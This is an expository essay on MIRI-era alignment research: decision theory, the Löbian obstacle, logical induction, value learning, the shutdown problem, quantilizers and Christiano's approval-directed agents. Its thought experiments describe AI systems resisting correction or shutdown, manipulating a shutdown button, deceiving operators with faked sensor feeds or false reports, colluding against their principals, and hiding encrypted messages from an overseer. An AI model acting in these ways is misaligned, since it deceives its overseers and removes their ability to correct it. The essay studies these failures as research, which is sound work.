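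Researchers have made more progress on worlds that contain other agents. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors each try to predict the other by simulating them. Each simulation must include a simulation of the player running it, so neither ever finishes. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano (who also worked on MIRI's problems) proposed a solution called the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. When giving any definite answer would make that answer false, the oracle answers at random. The players can then reason about each other without an endless loop, and playing each move a third of the time is a stable result.

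*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses such an oracle to build a predictor with Solomonoff's preference for simplicity, and shows that agents using this predictor can give positive probability to worlds that include agents like themselves. The predictor's total error stays within the length of the shortest program for the true world, much as in Solomonoff's original setting. This is an advance on the problem MIRI posed. But no physical machine has a reflective oracle, and agents that reason with one know every consequence of their beliefs. An agent that accurately predicts itself and others could also have any goal, so the result bears on alignment only if someone uses it to specify what a system should pursue.

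### What makes a decision good

AIXI compares actions by feeding each one into the same program and comparing the outputs. Emmy has no such program. She will take exactly one action, and which one she takes is a fact about the world like any other, so comparing her options requires a definition of what "would have happened" if she had taken another.

Soares and Fallenstein use a prisoner's dilemma against a copy to illustrate the difficulty. An agent and its copy sit in separate rooms, and each can share or keep. They get \$2 each if both share and \$1 each if both keep. If only one keeps, the keeper gets \$3 and the sharer gets nothing.

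Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. The agent's choice can't physically affect the other room, so let $p$ be the fixed probability that the copy shares. Keeping is worth $3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p$ dollars and sharing is worth $2p$. Keeping wins by a dollar whatever $p$ is. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. If the copy makes the same choice 98% of the time, then

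$$\text{share: } 0.98 \times 2 = 1.96, \qquad \text{keep: } 0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 3 = 1.04,$$

so the agent should share. A pair of causal reasoners ends up with about half as much money as a pair of evidential ones.

If an agent using evidential reasoning notices that people carry umbrellas when it rains, it might carry one to make it rain. Defenders of evidential reasoning reply that an agent which knows why it is carrying the umbrella won't treat this as evidence of rain. Evidential reasoning also fails when the agent is certain what it will do. Any other action then has probability zero, so the expected result of that action is 0/0, which is undefined.

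MIRI hoped to define logical counterfactuals, which would describe what else would be different if a given algorithm produced a different output. For example, if an agent's algorithm made a different choice, a copy of the agent would make that choice too, but the weather would stay the same. Nobody had a satisfactory definition, however, and it was unclear how to treat a copy written in another programming language or one that matched the agent's choices only 98% of the time.

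Wei Dai's updateless decision theory avoids part of the problem by choosing a policy in advance. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice draws a high or a low card, with even odds, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time. Showing a low card costs her nothing in that round, but if she always does it, Bob will know that any hidden card is high. She will then lose a dollar on every high card, or 50 cents on average. An updateless agent keeps even the low card hidden, because it would have committed to that beforehand. This works only if the earlier self could foresee every situation, which an agent smaller than its world generally can't.

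An agent can make a bad choice even when it is alone in a room. Suppose a program can take a \$5 note or a \$10 note, and it knows its own code and how the room works. It looks for a proof that taking the \$5 leads to more money than taking the \$10. If it finds one, it takes the \$5, and otherwise it takes the \$10. Let $P$ be the statement "if the program takes the \$5 it gets \$5, and if it takes the \$10 it gets \$0".

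If the program found a proof of $P$, it would take the \$5. The first half of $P$ would then be true. So would the second half, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The program can therefore prove that if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, any theory that proves this about a statement also proves the statement. So with enough time, the program proves $P$ and takes the \$5.

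Nothing in this reasoning is false, and more thinking doesn't correct it. Making the agent slightly unsure of its own behaviour often doesn't help either. An agent that always turns left might believe it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and so avoid turning right. Forcing it to try every action occasionally gives it real data, but the data may mislead it. For example, a security guard can benefit from an unpredictable theft but not from being the kind of guard who steals.

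Demski and Garrabrant think the example shows that nobody can yet say what people do when they compare actions, even in a case this simple. They don't expect real machines to leave \$10 on the table. Soares and Fallenstein make a stronger claim about safety, that causal reasoning might be good enough for a smarter-than-human system and still make it systematically act badly, even with the right goals. That is plausible for AI systems that often deal with copies of themselves, but their argument rests on toy cases.

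The work on copies led to one positive result in 2014, when a group that included Christiano and several MIRI researchers showed that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without becoming exploitable. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents this to mathematicians as an active area with many open problems, but warns that AI agents might use the same transparency to collude against the people they work for. Better decision theory could therefore make some safety problems worse. In one proposal the paper describes, people would change their agents' options and incentives so that no person ends up worse off, without having to predict how the agents will play.

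### Trusting a successor

If an AI system can rewrite itself or build a better replacement, any assurance people had about the first version is useful only if it carries over to later ones. LessWrong's *tiling agents* describes the desired pattern, in which each agent creates a similar or slightly better one, and the problem of how the original can trust that its goals will survive. The original can't work out what its successor will do in every situation, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be smarter. It has to trust the successor's reasoning in general, a problem MIRI named Vingean reflection after the writer Vernor Vinge.

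MIRI's researchers began with agents that act only on proof, because people already use formal proof where they want very high reliability. Let $T$ be the parent's theory, and write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". The parent does something only after proving in $T$ that it is safe, and it wants a successor that follows the same rule. It can then reason that if the successor takes action $a$, the successor must have proved that $a$ is safe. To conclude that $a$ really is safe, the parent needs

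$$\Box\,\text{safe}(a) \rightarrow \text{safe}(a).$$

It can't list the successor's actions in advance, so it needs this for all of them. An agent that wants to accept whatever its own theory proves needs $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ for every statement $\varphi$. This looks harmless, since it only expresses confidence in the theory that the parent already uses. But Löb's theorem is

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi,$$

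where $T \vdash$ means that $T$ proves what follows. The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, and add "not $\varphi$" to $T$ as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$. But if $T$ doesn't prove $\varphi$, then adding "not $\varphi$" causes no contradiction. The enlarged theory has therefore proved its own consistency, which by Gödel's result means that it is inconsistent. Since adding "not $\varphi$" produces a contradiction, $T$ proves $\varphi$.

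A parent that accepts the principle for every statement therefore has a theory that proves every statement, including that giving the diamond to the thief is safe and that 0 = 1. A parent with a consistent theory can accept the principle only for statements it can already prove, so the principle can't help it trust conclusions that it can't prove itself. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

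A parent agent with a stronger theory can trust a successor with a weaker one. But that successor can trust only something weaker still, whereas self-improvement is supposed to produce stronger successors. Letting agents trust their successors without a reason leads to a different failure. An agent that has to press a button once, on any day it likes, can reason every day that it can wait because tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, and so it never presses it.

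MIRI found partial solutions between these two failures. When Demski and Garrabrant wrote, these solutions covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any option above a fixed threshold. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated working note, considers an agent that can only roughly predict which action its future self will judge best. It finds that the prediction error passes into the final result without growing. But for the agent to preserve its way of choosing, the error also has to shrink to zero as the agent learns, and the note doesn't establish that it will.

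Current self-improving systems rely on tests rather than proofs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues study coding agents that edit their own code, where the usual method favours versions with high benchmark scores. They found that a version's score doesn't match its potential to produce better descendants. So the tests are an unreliable guide even to later capability, which is much easier to measure than a goal. This supports MIRI's view that the problem is real. But the Löbian obstacle itself matters only to agents that rely on something close to proof, and nobody has shown how a solution to it would constrain a system produced by a network's weights and a benchmark score.

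### Prices for unproved statements

A less demanding agent would accept being fairly confident of statements it can't yet prove. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this. It requires a statement to be at least as likely as anything that implies it. Let $\varphi$ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is a 7. If $\varphi$ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so an ideal reasoner must be as sure of $\varphi$ as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before doing any calculation. Real reasoners are uncertain about what follows from things they already know, which is called logical uncertainty.

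*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) modelled this with a market. On each day $n$ the reasoner sets a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ from \$0 to \$1 for every sentence $\varphi$ of a formal language. A share in $\varphi$ is worth \$1 if $\varphi$ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents means the reasoner assigns $\varphi$ a probability of 70%. A slow theorem prover publishes a growing list of proved sentences, $D_1 \subseteq D_2 \subseteq \dots$. Traders see the prices and buy or sell shares.

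Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the proof appears, every further share brings a certain profit of 50 cents. The trader has risked a limited amount and can gain without limit. To define this in general, call a world plausible on day $n$ if it assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that agrees with $D_n$ and the basic rules of "and", "or" and "not". If $T_i$ is what the trader buys and sells on day $i$, including the cash, and $\mathbb{W}$ gives its value in a plausible world, the trader exploits the market when the set

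$$\Big\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n \Big\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that **no efficiently computable trader exploits the market**. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to produce its orders for day $n$ grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$. A reasoner whose prices meet the criterion is a logical inductor. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation, notes that the choice of polynomial time isn't crucial.

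Traders can correct the prices without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the prover has shown that at least one of $\varphi$ and $\psi$ holds, but shares in them cost only 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost \$5 and are worth at least \$10 in every plausible world, even if nobody ever proves either sentence. If the prices stayed that low, a trader could make unlimited money.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can always find prices that meet the criterion. Each day their algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one large trader, giving each a budget. On day $n$ it searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world, so the large trader's total gain never exceeds $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 1$ dollar. If any single trader could exploit the market, the large trader could too, so no trader can.

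The search always succeeds because the traders' orders must change smoothly with the prices. This requirement also keeps the reasoner out of paradoxes, such as those posed by sentences of the form "the price of this sentence on day $n$ is below 80 cents". Each of these is true if its price that day is below 80 cents and false otherwise. If traders could jump from buying to selling at exactly 80 cents, no price would settle the market. With smooth orders, the price ends up so close to 80 cents that traders can't profit by betting on which side it is on.

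Let $\varphi_n$ be the sentence that the digit of $\pi$ at position $\text{Ack}(n,n)$ is a 7. The Ackermann function, $\text{Ack}$, grows so fast that $\text{Ack}(4,4)$ has more digits than anyone could write down, so computing the digit at that position is hopeless even though the sentence is short. Suppose these digits look random to every efficient trader, with one in ten being a 7. If the price of $\varphi_n$ kept returning to 15 cents, a trader could sell at 15 cents, pay out a dollar one time in ten, and earn 5 cents a share on average. To limit its losses, it would need to wait for old bets to settle before making new ones. If the price kept returning to 5 cents, the trader could profit by buying. Since no trader can exploit the market, $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)$ approaches 0.1. When the prover settles a particular digit, the price of that sentence goes to 0 or 1.

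Much else follows from the criterion in the same way. Suppose a program can generate a list of theorems efficiently, so that the time it takes to write down the $n$th one grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$. The inductor then learns to give high probability to the $n$th theorem by day $n$, even if its proof appears much later. Every price converges, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. The inductor also learns to trust its future opinions, roughly in the sense that

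$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid \mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p.$$

If it learned that it would later consider $\varphi$ more than 95% likely, it would consider $\varphi$ at least about 95% likely now. This is close to the trust that agents relying on proof cannot have because of the Löbian obstacle, but it applies to beliefs rather than decisions.

Garrabrant and colleagues had collected 17 properties that earlier writers wanted from such a reasoner. Their algorithm has 12 of them, and ten of those follow from it being computable and hard to exploit. That is good evidence that they found a natural definition. The algorithm can't have all 17, because some conflict. For instance, it learns that any particular search, however long, won't find a contradiction in arithmetic, but it never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent.

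Logical induction is also useless as a practical method, which its inventors acknowledge. It is extremely slow, and it has no way to direct its computation towards the questions that matter most. Worse, its guarantees hold only eventually, and no algorithm can work out in general how long that will take. Suppose an algorithm could compute, for any sentence and any level below \$1, a deadline by which the sentence's price would have to rise above that level if the sentence were provable. Someone could then test whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking its price against these deadlines. If the sentence were provable, the search would find a proof. If it were not, its price would stay some distance below \$1 and so miss a deadline. This procedure would determine whether any given sentence is provable, which Turing and Church showed no algorithm can do. The theorems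 therefore place no limit on how wrong the price of a particular sentence can be on a given day.

Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that engineers could relate the shortcuts in a practical system to an ideal known to behave well, as some machine-learning methods relate to Bayesian inference. That would give people a reason to trust a system's reasoning about programs or about itself. The researchers supplied the ideal but did not connect it to a practical system. *Math for AI safety* suggests a use in the theory of cooperation, where $\varphi$ is the statement that another program will cooperate and an agent adjusts its confidence in $\varphi$ while still looking for a proof. This connects two parts of agent foundations but does not connect either part to a trained network.

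### The problems regrouped

*Embedded Agency*, which began as a series of illustrated posts in 2018, presented these topics as consequences of the single fact that a real agent is part of its world. Demski and Garrabrant sorted the problems into four clusters.

| What is true of an agent inside its world | Cluster | Problems from the 2014 agenda |
|---|---|---|
| It has no fixed boundary where inputs and outputs cross | Decision theory | Counterfactuals, dealing with copies |
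| It is smaller than the world | Embedded world-models | Naturalised induction, logical uncertainty, ontology identification |
| It can reason about itself and improve | Robust delegation | Vingean reflection, value learning, corrigibility |
| It is made of parts | Subsystem alignment | None directly |

They warn against treating these as separate problems. For example, an agent can improve itself because it consists of parts, and a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which blurs the boundary between inputs and outputs. The regrouping also put people and their AI systems in the same position as an agent and its successor, because in both cases something less capable has to pass on a goal to something more capable that it can't fully predict.

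The largest addition was subsystem alignment. When people don't know how to solve a problem, they often search through many possible programs and keep one that performs well. If the search is broad enough, the program it finds may itself be searching for something. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a search for a good pizza-maker that finds one that enjoys kneading dough. It makes excellent pizza as long as pizza requires dough, but if conditions changed, pursuing its own goal might no longer produce good pizza. Machine learning is a search of this kind, so this part of agent foundations applies to trained models and doesn't depend on anyone designing a mind from scratch. It explains why a network might contain an optimiser with its own goal, but it offers no way to find out whether a particular network does.

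## Goals and correction in MIRI's programme

An agent could reason perfectly, trust its successors for good reasons, and still pursue a goal that its designers got wrong. The other two challenges in MIRI's 2014 agenda, stating beneficial goals and keeping the agent open to correction, address this problem. MIRI's researchers wanted both because they considered mistakes in early systems inevitable.

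### Finding diamond in a new physics

Soares and Fallenstein set aside the philosophy of human values and asked how to rate a system on a concrete goal, the amount of diamond in the world. Programmers could define diamond as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. AIXI can't pursue even this goal, because it maximises observed rewards. An agent with this goal has to count the diamond in its model of the world. If the model uses different concepts from the goal, the agent must first identify what in the model corresponds to diamond, a problem called ontology identification.

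In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines programmers who think in terms of atoms and write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's model. The system then learns nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic objects that count as atoms, so the tool finds no carbon. The sensible response would be to treat a nucleus with six protons as a carbon atom, but nothing in the design makes the system do so.

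Such a system would keep working, but it would devote all its effort to a theory it has practically ruled out. Suppose it is 99.9999% sure of the new physics. It could build a factory that makes a thousand tonnes of diamond if the new physics is right and nothing otherwise, but the tool scores this plan at zero. It could also search for basic carbon atoms, which would yield one gram of diamond if the old physics is right. The tool scores that plan at a millionth of a gram, so the system prefers it.

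One remedy is to translate the goal from the old model into the new one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, tried this for very simple models at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI then called itself. Let $U(t)$ be the value of state $t$ in the old model, and let $\phi(t \mid s)$ be the probability with which state $s$ of the new model translates to $t$. The value of $s$ is then

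$$U'(s) = \sum_t \phi(t \mid s)\, U(t).$$

De Blanc's program searches for a translation $\phi$, and another in the reverse direction, that let each model simulate the other. It translates a state of the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back. The closer this result is to the new model's prediction, the better the translation. The program also runs this test in the opposite direction and compares the two models' predictions of sensor readings.

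In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best translation from ten runs matches each old end with the same end of the new corridor and splits the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle positions. The agent therefore goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

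The corridor is an easy case because the agent can see when it has reached an end. In the vault, the old model might have two states, "diamond present" and "diamond gone", and a camera that is always accurate. The new model adds a third state, in which the diamond is gone and the picture is fake. If no available action would ever expose the fake, this state leads to the same sensor readings as "diamond present". De Blanc's criterion favours translations that preserve predicted sensor readings, so it tends to map the fake state to "diamond present", and the translated goal becomes something close to "keep the diamond on camera". De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it isn't feasible for large models.

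In 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, tried to get around this difficulty with a system that describes each state by what it implies about future observations. In their example, a system is supposed to put a sandwich in a room. It could instead hold a printed picture up to the camera, put a rock of the right weight on the scale, and trick the person watching. But if the camera moved, it would show that the picture was only paper, so a system that took future observations into account would have a reason to distinguish the picture from the sandwich.

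This fails if the system feeds its own sensors a complete virtual reality, since no future observation would then reveal the deception. Taylor and colleagues suggest also requiring the system's description of the world to change slowly. Just before entering the virtual reality, the system could still have looked and seen no sandwich, so its description a moment later should still be close to "no sandwich". They did not formalise this idea.

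Soares expected a solution to need models with several levels, since people rarely think of the things around them as atoms. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues revived the problem for trained networks under the name "eliciting latent knowledge". Researchers who study natural latents ask when different models will share the same high-level concepts.

### Learning what people value

An agent that could find anything in its model would still need someone to tell it what to look for, and Soares doubts that anyone can specify this by hand. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training a simple system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and posture, then building an intelligent system to maximise that happiness. The intelligent system would do best by manufacturing vast numbers of cheap smiling machines, a flaw Hibbard later acknowledged.

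Soares explains the failure with three quantities: the number of human-shaped things that look happy, their size, and their moral worth. In nearly all of human experience these things have been people, so size and moral worth have hardly varied. Hibbard's goal includes only the number, which is highest when the things are tiny and morally worthless. If programmers forbid the machines, the system still maximises the number by the next best method, such as drugging people or manipulating the pleasure centres of their brains.

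Programmers can't write down a rule for recognising cats either, but they can train a system to do it. Soares considers treating values the same way. People would label outcomes as good or bad, and the system would learn to rate new ones. Its goal would then depend on how it generalised from those labels. In a traditional story about machine learning, an army trains a network to spot tanks and finds that it has learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The details differ even between MIRI's own papers, so the story may be a legend. But Taylor and colleagues also report an account from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory trained a classifier to identify bugs on microscope slides. It did very well by measuring the bubbles in the slides, which indicated the type of bug because the laboratory had prepared each type on a different day.

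A system might fill such gaps with what it knows about people. In a "do what I mean" design, the system models its operator, works out what the operator prefers, and acts on that. It can't infer these preferences only from what the operator likes to see. Suppose the operator has a friend who needs to go into hiding. The system could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend the resources it saved on improving the operator's life, and report that the friend is safe. The operator might prefer to see this outcome but wouldn't want what actually happened. The system could also change the operator's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. Programmers can't simply forbid it to influence the operator, since every question it asks influences the operator to some degree.

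Part of this problem now looks easier than it did in 2015. Soares worried that a system might spend one week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and only much later ask whether happy-looking things need brains. Current language models can already identify that people care more about the brains than about wind or elevation. But Soares also warned that a system can understand what its designers intended without being motivated to do it, and better knowledge of people doesn't solve that.

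### Asking when the data fit two goals

Ambiguity identification means detecting that the training data fit several goals with different implications for a new case, and then asking a person. Taylor and colleagues point to KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, a method from 2008. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far. It decides a case by itself only if all the remaining hypotheses give the same answer, and otherwise it asks.

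In the vault, the learner might start with two candidate goals, "keep the diamond" and "keep the picture", and the 10,000 training thefts would leave it with both. To stop a thief, it could lock the inner door without asking, because that plan succeeds under either goal. Replacing the camera feed with a recording succeeds only under "keep the picture", so it would stop and ask a person before doing that. When the person answers that this would be a failure, it permanently discards "keep the picture".

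If the learner starts with $N$ definite hypotheses about the goal and one of them is right, it asks at most $N-1$ questions. It asks only when hypotheses disagree, so each correct answer eliminates at least one, and the right one always survives. The learner never makes a mistake, because it acts only when all the remaining hypotheses agree. Unlike the rule of three, these guarantees don't require new cases to resemble old ones.

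They require the right goal to be on the list. If the list contains only "keep the picture" and "keep the weight on the stand", a heavy glass copy may satisfy both goals, in which case the system won't ask about it. The answers also have to be correct. If a person misses a swapped diamond and calls the plan a success, the learner will discard the right goal, "keep the diamond".

Adding hypotheses makes it more likely that the right one is on the list, but it also adds irrelevant ones. If one of them is "keep the diamond unless it is windy", the system has to ask whether the wind matters. Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient methods only for simple collections of hypotheses, such as small finite lists. One version of KWIK learning tolerates some cases in which no hypothesis is right, but the number of questions it asks can grow exponentially, even when all the hypotheses are linear. A list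 that could describe the possible goals of a neural network would be far beyond these methods.

A system could also act cautiously without asking. MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of the 2016 agenda, uses the example of a cooking robot that finds the fridge understocked and has to decide whether to cook the cat. A robot that identifies ambiguity would ask whether cats are food. A robot with a conservative concept of food would assume they aren't, since missing a possible ingredient does less harm than cooking a pet. Nobody at MIRI knew how to define conservative concepts in general. A concept that includes only the training examples is too narrow to be useful, and the simplest concept that fits them may include many strange cases.

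### The shutdown problem

Any of these methods could fail, so MIRI also wanted agents that would accept correction. Most goals give an agent a reason to resist correction. Suppose the vault's AI has the goal "keep the picture" and learns that its developers intend to replace this with "keep the diamond". It can expect fewer good pictures after the change, so it has a reason to prevent it, perhaps by behaving well until nobody can change its goal.

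*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and makes sure that any agents it creates are corrigible too.

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that has no incentive to resist correction, rather than one that has an incentive but can't act on it. Penalties for deception don't achieve this, because an agent that would still benefit from misleading people has a reason to search for ways of doing so that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread.

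They began with the crudest kind of correction, an off switch. The agent takes one action, people either press the button or don't, and the agent takes a second action. The programmers have a normal goal $U_N$, which may be flawed, and a goal $U_S$ that rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into a single goal that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
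2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues the normal goal.

The obvious method is to give the agent a fixed score for shutting down after a press. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and people will press the button half the time. The agent can change this chance to 10% or 90%, but the effort reduces the value of normal operation to 9. Its expected scores are:

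| Score for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **5** → | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

If the score for shutting down is too low, the agent obstructs the shutdown button. If the score is too high, the agent tries to get people to press the button, possibly by doing something alarming. The agent leaves the button alone when the score matches the value of normal operation, but that value changes over time. If good luck raises it from 10 to 30, an agent whose shutdown score is fixed at 10 will start obstructing the button.

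### An agent that is indifferent to the button

Stuart Armstrong's technique of utility indifference keeps the two values equal. In the version that Soares and colleagues studied, the agent's goal after a first action $a$ is

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button,}\\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if somebody does,}\end{cases}$$

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a].$$

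The adjustment $f$ cancels the score the agent expects from shutting down and substitutes what it would have expected from normal operation. With or without a press, the agent then expects the same amount:

$$\mathbb{E}[U;\, a] = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a].$$

The agent won't give up any of its score merely to change the chance that the button is pressed. After a press, $f$ is already fixed, so the agent can raise its score only by shutting down properly. This behaviour meets requirement 1 and a literal reading of requirement 5.

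The last equation no longer contains $U_S$, so until someone presses the button, the agent acts as though nobody ever will. Suppose it is writing new software for the vault doors, and making the doors obey the button would take one extra second. It won't spend that second, no matter how much damage the doors could do after a shutdown. This violates requirement 4. In MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the text of a talk at Google, Soares adds that such an agent would approve an update that deletes every reference to the button as dead code.

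Requirements 2 and 3 fail as well, even though the construction seemed to guarantee them. Soares and colleagues imagine a coin toss worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin shows tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}]$ is then 10, so the agent builds the arm.

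In the vault, such an agent could arrange to shut itself down after every successful theft and expect a perfect record. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit to doing something destructive whenever a theft succeeded, so that people would press it. It would also have reason to stop people from pressing the button after good news.

The agent makes the same mistake as someone who carries an umbrella to bring on rain. Soares and colleagues thought that counterfactual reasoning might correct this, but MIRI had no satisfactory theory of counterfactuals. They considered the failure of requirement 4 harder to fix, because it comes from the compensation that makes the agent indifferent. Armstrong's own version avoids that failure, but his agent acts as if it had false beliefs and takes bad gambles. It is also unclear what counts as shutting down. If an agent is halfway through constructing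 a building, stopping its machinery at once might endanger people, but taking the building down safely could keep the agent running for days.

Soares and colleagues used this button as a small model of correction and didn't expect anyone to install it in a real machine. The model is easier than the real problem in one respect, because it lets developers choose the utility function, which they can't do when they train a network. But the failure of utility indifference doesn't show that corrigible systems are impossible, since a trained system that doesn't strictly maximise anything might accept correction without satisfying any such equation.

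*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a 2025 paper by Aran Nayebi, replaced the balance between two goals with a strict ranking of five. The agent has separate scores for deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, limiting its impact, and doing its task. The weights on these scores are so far apart that success at the task can't make up for a failure to defer. Since access to the switch outranks the task, this agent has a reason to spend the extra second on the vault doors. Nayebi proved that the design is corrigible in a one-round game where the person and the machine each see only part of the situation, and extended the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents.

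The extended guarantee allows for small errors in learning the five scores and limits the resulting chance of a violation. This is progress on requirement 4, but the errors have to stay small in the situations the agent meets, and small errors in training don't ensure this after conditions change. Nayebi also proved that no algorithm can determine, for every agent an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever violate corrigibility, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

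### Agents that don't try too hard

Designers can also reduce the damage from a wrong goal by limiting how hard the agent pursues it. One idea is to penalise the agent's impact, which programmers could measure by comparing the expected future with the one that would follow if the agent did nothing. Taylor and colleagues describe an agent that has to build a house. Living in the house would change the owner's life, which counts as impact, so the agent could lower its penalty by building the house and keeping the owner out.

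Another idea is to let the agent stop searching once it finds a plan that is good enough, but this doesn't rule out extreme plans. If the agent needs a 99.9% chance of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips, the first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which would meet that requirement.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in 2015. It starts with ordinary actions, such as plans a human guard might come up with, and a probability for each. It ranks the actions by how well they are likely to achieve the goal, keeps the best fraction $q$, and chooses from these at random in proportion to their original probabilities.

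If an action has ordinary probability $P(a)$, the quantilizer chooses it with probability $Q(a) \le P(a)/q$, because discarding the other actions only scales up those that remain. For any harm $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a P(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of an ordinary action, and this bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is. If ordinary actions cause a catastrophe one time in a million and $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer causes one at most once in ten thousand choices on average.

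Suppose one ordinary plan in a million fakes the vault's picture, and the camera reward ranks that plan first. An agent that maximises the reward will choose it, while the quantilizer has a one in ten thousand chance of choosing it. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy against the worst harm that could be hidden in the actions, provided that ordinary actions are fairly safe on average.

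The bound is useless when hardly any ordinary action solves the task. If only one plan in a billion works, the quantilizer needs a $q$ of about one in a billion to find it reliably. The bound on the chance of catastrophe is then $10^{-6}/10^{-9} = 1{,}000$, which rules out nothing because probabilities can't exceed 1. Many of the tasks people would want a superhuman system to do are probably like this. The bound also weakens with repetition. Over 10,000 choices at $q = 0.01$, it allows an average of one catastrophe. Taylor and colleagues consider choosing the set of ordinary actions the main problem, because a random action from the set has to be safe and a random action from its top 1% has to be good enough for the task.

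### MIRI's agenda for machine learning

In its 2016 agenda, MIRI planned to spend about half of its research time on machine learning, which complicates the common picture of it as indifferent to the field. It wanted to prepare for advanced AI that might arrive fairly soon and develop directly from existing techniques. Several of the agenda's eight topics continued earlier work. Ambiguity identification, low impact and corrigibility were already on the 2014 agenda, the work on sandwiches and cameras grew out of ontology identification, and quantilizers became the leading example of "mild optimisation". Conservative concepts and the imitation of humans had no counterpart in the 2014 agenda.

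Taylor and colleagues aimed for guarantees that would seem extreme in ordinary machine learning, such as that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. They also rejected methods that work only as long as the system doesn't discover some fact or think of some strategy. This is close to Christiano's standard, and they credit him with the beginnings of many of the agenda's ideas. He most influenced the work on human imitation and on informed oversight, which means training a system to act in ways that its overseer can judge accurately.

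An overseer can fail at this even if it is more intelligent than the system it oversees. Taylor and colleagues imagine one system that draws pictures of cats and another that checks them for secret messages to a third system. The first system could encrypt its messages with the third one's public key and hide them in the pictures' least significant bits, which would be random even without a message. The checker would have no effective way to tell these pictures from ones without messages.

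## Christiano's training schemes and the cases that break them

MIRI's designs begin with a goal and are meant to limit the damage if that goal is wrong. Christiano wanted to train useful systems without anyone writing down a long-term goal. He worked through a series of proposals, often finding the flaw in one himself and designing the next to avoid it.

### Approval instead of goals

Christiano's early proposal was the approval-directed agent. He describes a person, Hugh, and a machine, Arthur. Whenever Arthur has to act, it predicts how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent compares outcomes instead:

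$$\text{goal-directed: } \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(\text{outcome}) \mid a], \qquad \text{approval-directed: } \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[\text{Hugh's rating of } a].$$

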